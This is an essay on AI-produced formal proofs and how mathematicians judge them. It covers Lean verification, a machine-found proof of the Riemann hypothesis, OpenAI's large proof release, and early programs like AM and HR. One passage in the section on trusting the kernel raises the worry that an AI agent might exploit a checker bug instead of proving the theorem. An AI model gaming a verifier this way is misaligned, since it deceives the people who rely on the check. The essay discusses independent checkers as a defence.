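To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, we can write S for "the number after", so that 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0. Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + Sb = S(a + b). The proof is then

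SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0.

The rule for Sb gives the first two equalities, and the rule for 0 gives the last. A program can confirm each equality by matching symbols against the rule, which requires no understanding of numbers.

Most people who write formal proofs today use a language called Lean. Mathlib, the library that Gangloff studied, is written in Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every proof. An AI model may make many wrong attempts, but the kernel should accept only a complete proof in which every step is valid. As Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

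Writing out every step of a proof used to be slow work for experts. Specialists measure the extra length by the "de Bruijn factor", the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). In 2026 AI began doing most of this work. Quanta Magazine's series *Transformation* reports that in September, Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines. By November they could do it in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a startup, then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry whose published proof fills more than 10,000 pages. The company reported 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable.

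### What people still have to trust

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and forget that Lean counts 0 as one of them. The formal statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

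That slip is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the resulting statement. A slip that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the author wrote that the equation has no solutions for *some* exponent above 2, rather than every exponent above 2, a proof for cubes alone would be enough, and mathematicians have had one since the eighteenth century. The kernel would accept that proof, and a careless reader might announce that a computer had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

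An expert would catch either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. Buzzard points out that a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 crucial lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of its definitions carefully. The code may also prove something other than the advertised theorem. He found that in around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI published in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

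People must also trust the kernel, which is itself software. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people soon found several in the kernel and in other checkers. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to.

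The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner counts 36 checkers for Lean. He also created one called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false proof. That guarantee assumes the standard axioms of set theory, as does nearly all other mathematics.

### Certainty without insight

A formal proof of a deep theorem looks like a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, in that no step stands out as more important than the others. The line that contains the decisive idea is presented in the same way as the line that moves a bracket, because the kernel checks only that each is valid. A mathematician who reads an ordinary proof learns a lot from what the author emphasizes, apologizes for or calls routine. Tao calls these signs "natural friction", because readers can see from them where to slow down. He was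 very frustrated as he worked through the analyst Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, but he came to understand how Bourgain thought by doing so.

Mathematicians first argued about certainty without insight after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that it could not contain any of them, because each arrangement would allow an even smaller map that needed five colours, so no map needs a fifth colour.

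The proof of the four color theorem relied on a computer for a part that nobody could check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on something like an experiment. Georges Gonthier largely answered that worry in 2005 with a formal proof. But William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, had written in 1994 that the controversy reflected people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it. He thought mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work helps people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

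The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is a more extreme case. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that it can't be done. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but including 7,825 makes it impossible. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, which the three researchers reduced to just under a trillion cases. A supercomputer ruled out every case in two days and produced a 200-terabyte record. Other programs can check that record, but it contains no explanation of why colouring first fails at 7,825.

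Both proofs answered the question but told people little else. But sometimes the best ideas come after the first proof. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published 500 pages arguing that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. His proof was nearly complete, but most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. Évariste Galois then explained which equations have such formulas, using the symmetries among their solutions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. Someone judging the result by Ruffini's 500 pages would have had little idea of what it could lead to.

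### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The function is also a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime number p, so it contains information about the primes. These formulas work only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one natural way to extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis states that every other zero has real part ½.

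The position of the zeros determines how regularly the primes are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let Li(x) be the standard estimate, which is the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant C and every x from 2 upward,

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x.

For a 100-digit number x, this means the estimate gets roughly the first half of the digits of π(x) right. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes this as the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value.

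On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he had found a proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He also announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives similar control over primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his statement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper explaining the argument. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

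The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed the proof the next day. Their joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), applied four tests that Buzzard had published eight days before the release.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
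| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools found that it proves exactly Mathlib's version. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several independent checkers, including con-leche. |

The first answer was unusually strong. The statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The checkers also worked on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports running his own tests and finding that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

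Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages, which would still take more than three years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge wrote that he had let the Lean version grow as long as possible because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. He guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

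He was right about that. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed it with six checkers. Sernau's team also made a "readable edition" of 300,000 lines, about four times as long as the compact one, so past a certain point making a proof shorter does not make it easier to follow.

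### What mathematicians could see at once

Mathematicians knew the proof mattered without reading it, because they had long before made the Riemann hypothesis the best-known open problem in their subject. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution in 2000. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and the proof removed the "if" from all of them. For example, four mathematicians showed in 1997 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes if the generalized hypothesis holds. Harald Helfgott later proved this without the assumption in more than 500 pages, and a formal version of his proof passed its checks ten days before Alpöge's announcement. The 1997 argument no longer depends on an unproved assumption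 either, although the four mathematicians had no part in removing it.

Number theorists were now in the same position as the mathematician in the earlier example, who can't read the verified proof of her own conjecture. Within days, hundreds of mathematicians judged the proof of the Riemann hypothesis interesting, which nobody could yet have done if premise (2) of the limit argument required people to understand why a result is true.

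They had much less evidence about the ideas in the proof. Four days after the release, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). Rubinstein's checks covered 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations on which the original proof depends. Many come from Mathlib, but others are new, and one of the new ones might be more useful than the theorem itself. Nobody had posed such a lemma as a problem or offered a prize for it, so it could go unnoticed on line nine million. Gangloff's measures might help someone find it, but in a proof this padded, many layers of earlier results may just be clutter.

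Yates suggests that this may be mathematics' move 37. The comparison fits in that a machine succeeded by a route no person had found. But the Go commentators could see the move and did not know whether it was good, whereas mathematicians know that the proof is correct but can't yet understand it.

Alessandro Masullo spent 12 years on a proof of the generalized hypothesis without using AI. He had planned another year of polishing, but his 940-page draft came out on the same day as Alpöge's proof. The Taiwanese report *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026) describes how readers using AI models found problems in the draft within about eight hours. Chapter 13, which should derive the conclusion, was only a placeholder. Yet the mathematical physicist John Baez thought Masullo's approach worth understanding even if it fails. So experts could find value in the ideas of a proof that may not work because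 Masullo had written them down, but they could not yet find such value in Alpöge's proof, which does work.

### What people have understood since

Rubinstein has gone furthest toward a readable account, writing a guide to the proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide reached 164 pages the day after the release and 265 the day after that. It covers only the original hypothesis, in the style of classical number theory. Rubinstein deduces the hypothesis from two estimates, which he proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. He reduces that inequality to thirteen smaller claims but proves none of them outright. He also works in full through the simplest case, which involves the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure eight.

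A specialist can therefore see the outline of the argument and where its difficulty lies, but still has to get some parts from the Lean code. This is some evidence that the proof is learnable under the formal definition, since someone who has read the guide should find the next part of the code less mysterious. But nobody has measured this, and the guide is a working draft that AI systems helped write. Tao warns that AI-written mathematics can be so smooth that it is "easy to read and hard to learn from", and that it tends to dwell on trivialities and hurry past, or even obscure, the most novel parts of an argument.

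Many people want to learn about the proof. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on it in Cambridge on 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians came and, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, packed the lecture theatre.

The 17 million lines may make the task look harder than it is. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million, and few people have complained that they can't read it. As Buzzard explained in *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026), that proof follows an exposition that three mathematicians wrote in 1995, so anyone who wants to understand the argument can read that instead. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is obscure mainly because nobody has written an equivalent exposition, and two weeks is a short time to write one. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and experts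 took until about 2006 to produce full accounts of it, even though he had written it in English. Some proofs might stay unreadable for ever, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems unlikely to be one of them, because it has already shrunk more than two-hundredfold.

### The dispute over what a proof is for

Some philosophers question what should count as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that for most of history nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Those ideas grew out of existing knowledge, and other people could develop them further. Readers could also, in principle, check a proof themselves, so they didn't have to take anyone's word that the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede therefore want proofs to be intelligible and shareable, which a formal proof by itself may not be.

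Their account explains well why so many mathematicians were unhappy about answers they had wanted all their lives, but it is less convincing as a definition. Hardly anyone has checked the classification of finite simple groups on their own, and according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it. Most mathematicians who used it before 2026 were trusting colleagues. De Toffoli and Duede accept that this happens in practice, and that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. A formal proof can be easier to check independently, at least for people with a big enough computer. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

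The definition also has an odd consequence for Alpöge's result. If Rubinstein or somebody else completes a readable account next year, the theorem will gain a proof in De Toffoli and Duede's sense, even though the Lean code will not have changed. It seems simpler to say that the theorem has a proof now and that people don't yet understand it. Their real complaint, that the code has so far taught people very little, is still true.

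Tao had already written in August that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He divides solving a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it by absorbing the result and using it in their own work. Finally, the field settles on "its right proof rather than its first proof" and puts that into textbooks. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable.

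AI speeds up the early stages far more than the later ones, so he expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can explain them. He proposes giving less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and textbook writing. He cites David Bessis, a mathematician and writer, whose April 2026 essay, *The fall of the theorem economy*, argued that mathematics should no longer mainly reward the production of proofs. On that view, when a proof has been verified but nobody can read it, most of the work that deserves credit still has to be done.

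Tao also proposes a stricter rule. He thinks people should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and should regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By that standard Alpöge's proof was not ready. But Rubinstein could start on his guide, and outsiders could check the code, only because Alpöge had made it public. The rule makes sense for journals, which certify finished work and have few referees. If it also limited what an open-ended system may build on, it would turn premise (2) of the limit argument, in its strictest form, into a policy. The system would have to set aside a correct result, and everything that depends on it, until someone could explain it in such a talk.

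Other mathematicians expect the ideas to emerge. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that will explain the "new ideas in this proof". They have some reason for optimism, since number theorists tried the methods they knew for more than 160 years, and a proof that succeeds probably does something they had not thought of. But the new element might be an enormous calculation, as it was for the four-colour theorem, and then people could understand the whole strategy and gain little from it. The 76,000-line version makes this less likely, because most of the original proof's length turned out to have nothing to do with the mathematics.

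### Machine results that people digested quickly

People have taken up some other machine results of 2026 much faster. In July Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about a result from an AI model, Fable. According to the conjecture, a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks area or volume near each point, is a constant other than zero. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

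One can check a counterexample of this kind by computing the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. Tao noted that this one was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. Since its correctness was never in doubt, he could go straight to asking how anyone might have thought of it.

The disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model found in May, also gave people something definite to study. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points the answer is five, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that for large n this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n¹⁺ᵋ for any fixed ε above zero. A disproof has to supply arrangements that exceed that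 limit for some fixed ε. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's argument, and others have since improved on it. An obvious way to begin was to look for arrangements with even more pairs.

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis held that any method needs at least 2ᵟⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Proofs in theoretical computer science can be very technical, but the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, which gave experts a second route to compare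 with OpenAI's.

All three results refute a conjecture by producing something: a map, an arrangement of points or a faster method. People can test such an object on small cases, change a part of it and see what breaks. The Riemann hypothesis offers no such object, because it is the claim that no zero lies outside the expected places. To understand why, a reader has to follow the argument itself. People can still learn to understand proofs like this. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is of the same kind, and people have taught it for thirty years. But Andrew Wiles had worked on the ideas for years and could explain them to others. Alpöge has said that he can't produce a readable account, and Tao describes current AI tools as opaque about how they reach their results.

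Fame helped in every one of these cases. Anyone who explains a step of the Riemann proof will have a large audience, and teams at several universities were willing to spend days of computing time to check it. Less famous results get much less help. Tao mentions a public database of Erdős's problems that has collected dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to check them, and in several cases the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to check them.

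## Judging the questions and ideas that machines choose for themselves

People find a machine's work hardest to judge when the machine also chose the question or idea. When a machine solves even an obscure Erdős problem, the judge already knows that Erdős thought it worth asking. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest successes in mathematics up to August had been answers to problems he posed. But a machine might instead define a new kind of number, or conjecture a link between two quantities that nobody had thought of comparing. No one has offered a prize for it or spent a career on it, so the judge has to decide from the definition or conjecture alone whether it deserves attention.

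In October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI released hundreds of new proofs at once, and nearly all of them answered questions that people had already asked.

### How mathematicians sorted 372 results

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, so it published work on roughly one problem in eleven. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) notes that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports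 that a result took, on average, about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service.

People found the important results quickly. Within a day, *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, had picked out 30 by choosing famous, old problems. Xiaolei Wu, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), opened the section on group theory and saw almost all the major open problems of his field. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) linked to five papers on percolation, the study of how things spread through random networks. The papers solved problems he had worked on without success in the 1990s and early 2000s.

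As with the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could do this without reading the proofs, because they already knew the questions. But Wu mentions colleagues who still maintained that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important.

The most admired result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), said that a human would have received "an instant Fields Medal" for it. Leech and colleagues called its significance unprecedented, but for its originality they quoted a verdict of "nothing much", since by its own account the paper mainly made two existing methods compatible. Proofs of the full Riemann hypothesis and its generalized version followed 45 days later and made the theorem redundant.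 Any lasting value in the paper must therefore be in its methods, which few of the people who called the result historic had looked at when they did so.

A popular measure of the release's importance also came from machines. Leech and colleagues report that it covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by the website ProofAtlas. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare problems two at a time and a statistical model to combine their verdicts. Verdicts from OpenAI and Anthropic models get full weight, and those from two Chinese model families get slightly less. The site warns that the result is not an expert consensus. Its criteria include a problem's fame among scholars and its wider recognition, so the ranking partly reflects what people already cared about. That makes the list fairly reasonable for judging a proof of an old conjecture,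 but the fame criterion would be useless for a question that a machine had just posed.

### What they recognized and what they could not assess

Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognized an idea as well as a theorem in the solutions to problems 207 and 335. The idea was a favourite trick of his, replacing a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended, and he found both papers in the solutions too. Sauer thought the two problems could not have been further apart. He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

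Sauer could appreciate what the machine had done because half of it was his own work. He knew what the trick was for and how surprising it was to find it there. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz was in nearly the opposite position. She had worked for many years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers are hard to find for a wide range of optimization problems. She sent her husband messages on the night OpenAI released a proof, and he published some of them in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

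The proof relies on a new code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that someone can detect errors by checking only a few places. Specialists use several such codes, including the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz could see that this one was neither, and she called it "alien craziness". She complained that the paper cited irrelevant work and relied on earlier results without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. She had to ask another OpenAI model what one component of the construction guaranteed, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper. She also suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

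Within hours, one of the people best qualified to judge the new code could describe it roughly but could not say whether it was a good idea or just a contraption that happened to work. The code was the closest the release came to a machine choosing its own concepts. It had an advantage over a concept that a machine offers by itself, because it had already done a job people cared about. If the model had produced only the definition, Moshkovitz would have had little reason to keep reading.

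Errors came to light quickly too. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers, and the other two depended on that paper's construction. The withdrawals illustrate a risk for any system that builds on its own results, because an error in one result can invalidate others that depend on it. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they considered normal for research mathematics. They found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate by then.

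Most of the judging was still to come. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, expected checking and digesting all the proofs to take months. In *oai-math-revised*, the mathematicians Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited volunteers to rewrite the manuscripts, which were often hard to follow and had incomplete citations. Missing citations make originality especially hard to judge, because readers can't tell a new idea from a borrowed one unless the borrowed idea is their own, as it was for Sauer. OpenAI promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

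### "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done"

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) objected to the whole exercise. Mathematicians had founded it a month earlier to resist AI companies' influence on their subject. Its members publicly promise not to work for those companies and not to publish text written by AI models (AHM, *The Association for Human Mathematics*, 2026). By 21 October it had 1,008 members, of whom 654 did their research without AI (Actu Alt Plus, *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI*, 2026).

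A response to the release in AHM's *Statements* (2026) says, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It also rejects OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject and points out that the company had ignored its own advisers. An independent group of leading mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI answered that it needed such tests to develop tools for science.

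Aaronson, a computer scientist, thought the sentence deserved the mockery it received online. He asked readers to imagine Hardy demanding to know who had asked Ramanujan to prove "all these bizarre new identities". He argued that mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, including a company that people hate. He saw no public interest in leaving them unsolved to protect mathematicians' careers, and no way to enforce a rule against solving them. But he agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, and he wanted to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

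The AHM's sentence is hard to defend as a claim about the questions. Mathematicians had published these problems because they wanted answers. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed one of them in 2007, and the model's answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. The AHM has a stronger case if it means that nobody asked for answers that came from a system nobody else could examine and arrived faster than anyone could read them. Wilton made a related complaint more precisely when he described open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries. He wrote that "the value they have is the value we have given them."

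Wilton's remark also explains why the release was relatively easy to judge. Aaronson's comparison fits a machine that invents its own questions better than it fits this release. Most of Ramanujan's identities did not answer questions that anyone in Cambridge had posed, so Hardy had to decide for himself whether they mattered. If a machine invents its own questions, it will be literally true that mathematicians didn't ask for the work, and they will need a reason to look at it.

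In August OpenAI's Noam Brown said that its model Astra was not yet "posing interesting new conjectures", as quoted by the blogger Alberto. Nicholas Williams similarly wrote, in reaction to the October release, that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. However, computers were choosing concepts and conjectures long before they could prove difficult theorems, and their output also had to satisfy human judges.

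### AM

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called AM (Automated Mathematician) and gave it no problem to solve. It began with a little over 100 elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb. Some rules made new concepts from old ones, and others estimated how interesting a concept or task was. AM kept a list of tasks, each with a numerical score and the reasons for it, and always worked on the one with the highest score.

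One rule was to look at extreme cases. After AM had developed something equivalent to whole numbers and their divisors, it used this rule to look for numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM's scores for the primes rose as it found them in one pattern after another. AM could not prove anything, but it found that every number it tried was a product of primes in only one way, and that even numbers seemed to be sums of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

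AM also looked at the other extreme, numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors and no smaller number has more than four. Lenat had not heard of such numbers and later learned that Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

People admired AM mainly for rediscovering things they already valued. Lenat dismissed many of its other concepts as losers, and most of the relationships it noticed were trivial. He also influenced the results, because he could interrupt a run to name a concept, which AM then gave a higher priority. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that his published descriptions did not match the program well enough for others to tell how much it had done without him.

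AM eventually ran out of good ideas because of how it represented them, not because of its human judges. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984) that AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp has its roots in mathematical logic, so a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. As AM's concepts became longer, a smaller share of the changes made sense.

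### Graffiti

In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston took a more modest approach with Graffiti, a program that made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and links. Graffiti used dozens of quantities that graph theorists already worked with and did not invent concepts of its own. It calculated these quantities for every graph in a stored collection and looked for inequalities that held in every case.

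One of Graffiti's conjectures was that in any connected graph, the average distance between two points is at most the independence number, which is the largest number of points one can choose without picking two that share a link. In a chain of three points, for instance, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3, and the independence number is 2 because the two end points share no link. Nobody had an obvious reason to compare these quantities. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

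A program like this can produce true inequalities without end, so Fajtlowicz needed a way to throw most of them out. His best-known filter, the Dalmatian heuristic, kept a conjecture only if it gave a better bound than the existing conjectures for at least one stored graph. Suppose three graphs have independence numbers 5, 6 and 8, and the existing conjectures guarantee at least 4, 6 and 5. The filter keeps a new conjecture that guarantees 3, 5 and 7, because 7 improves on 5 for the third graph. It discards one that guarantees 4, 5 and 5, even if that conjecture is true and nobody has ever stated it. When someone refuted a conjecture, Fajtlowicz could add the counterexample to the collection so that Graffiti would not produce that conjecture again.

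Fajtlowicz circulated the Graffiti conjectures that passed his filter to mathematicians in a list called *Written on the Wall*. Erdős and other well-known mathematicians worked on them, and the list led to dozens of papers. Any graph theorist could understand a Graffiti conjecture on sight, so the only difficulty was deciding which ones were worth the effort. The filter helped, but much of the interest came afterwards, because people value a conjecture more once good mathematicians have tried and failed to settle it. A new conjecture has no such history, so someone has to spend time on it before there is much evidence that it deserves the time.

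### HR

Simon Colton developed the program HR, named after Hardy and Ramanujan, at the University of Edinburgh in the late 1990s. Like AM, HR made its own concepts, but unlike AM it passed its conjectures to other programs that searched for proofs and counterexamples. It scored each concept with a weighted sum of several measurements, and the user could change the weights. The measurements included how simple the concept's definition was, how many of the available examples satisfied it, and how unusual the concept's way of sorting the examples was. A concept also scored higher if it appeared in good conjectures.

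HR's best-known invention is the refactorable number, a number divisible by the number of divisors it has. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6, and 9 has three (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by 3. HR also conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square, which is easy to prove. An odd number has only odd divisors, so an odd refactorable number must have an odd number of divisors, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. The definition looks arbitrary at first, but it may seem a little more interesting to a reader who has followed the proof.

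Colton published the concept as a machine invention in 1999, but the mathematicians Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined the same numbers in 1990 and called them tau numbers. By 2000 the *Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, a reference work whose editors decide what to include, had accepted 17 sequences from HR. Colton and his colleagues supplied each one with conjectures that HR had made about it. They also extended the program to look for connections between its sequences and those already in the encyclopedia, which gave the editors a reason to care about unfamiliar sequences.

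AM and HR both produced concepts that people had independently thought worth defining. The programs' measures of interest may have been good, since they agreed with human taste, or the human judges may have noticed only what resembled mathematics they knew. The successes fit both explanations equally well. To decide between them, someone would have to go back to the concepts that Lenat and Colton discarded and check whether any have since become useful.

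### Whether language models can do the first sorting

In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues tested whether language models share people's sense of what is interesting by asking both to rate mathematics problems. Some of the people came from a crowdsourcing website, and others had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many models broadly agreed with the average human rating, but most did not reproduce how widely people's ratings varied. The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also matched people's only weakly.

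Human disagreement is useful to an open-ended search. On Picbreeder, one visitor could publish an alien face that most others would have ignored. A model that reliably predicts the average opinion would be a poor substitute for such a crowd because it would leave out the people with unusual tastes. The participants were also not research mathematicians, and they rated problems that people had written for other people.

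Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues returned to HR's approach in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). They built an environment in which a program defines concepts, makes conjectures and tries to prove them, and they had a language model write and improve the formula that scores each concept. The resulting formulas led to more elementary number theory than hand-written ones did. But the researchers measured success by whether the program rediscovered known concepts, so it would have earned no credit for a valuable concept missing from their list. It is hard to see how else they could have automated the scoring.

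### Research ideas before and after testing

In most sciences, a person can judge an idea by reading a proposal or, later, by seeing the results. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared judgments at these two stages in a pair of experiments on machine-made research ideas in their own field, natural language processing.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers each wrote a proposal on one of seven set topics, and a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The team put all the proposals into the same format and style so that reviewers could not easily tell which ones the machine had written. Then 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10. The machine's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ones, a statistically significant difference. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that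 difference could have been due to chance. Most of the human participants had come up with their idea for the study and did not consider it one of their best.

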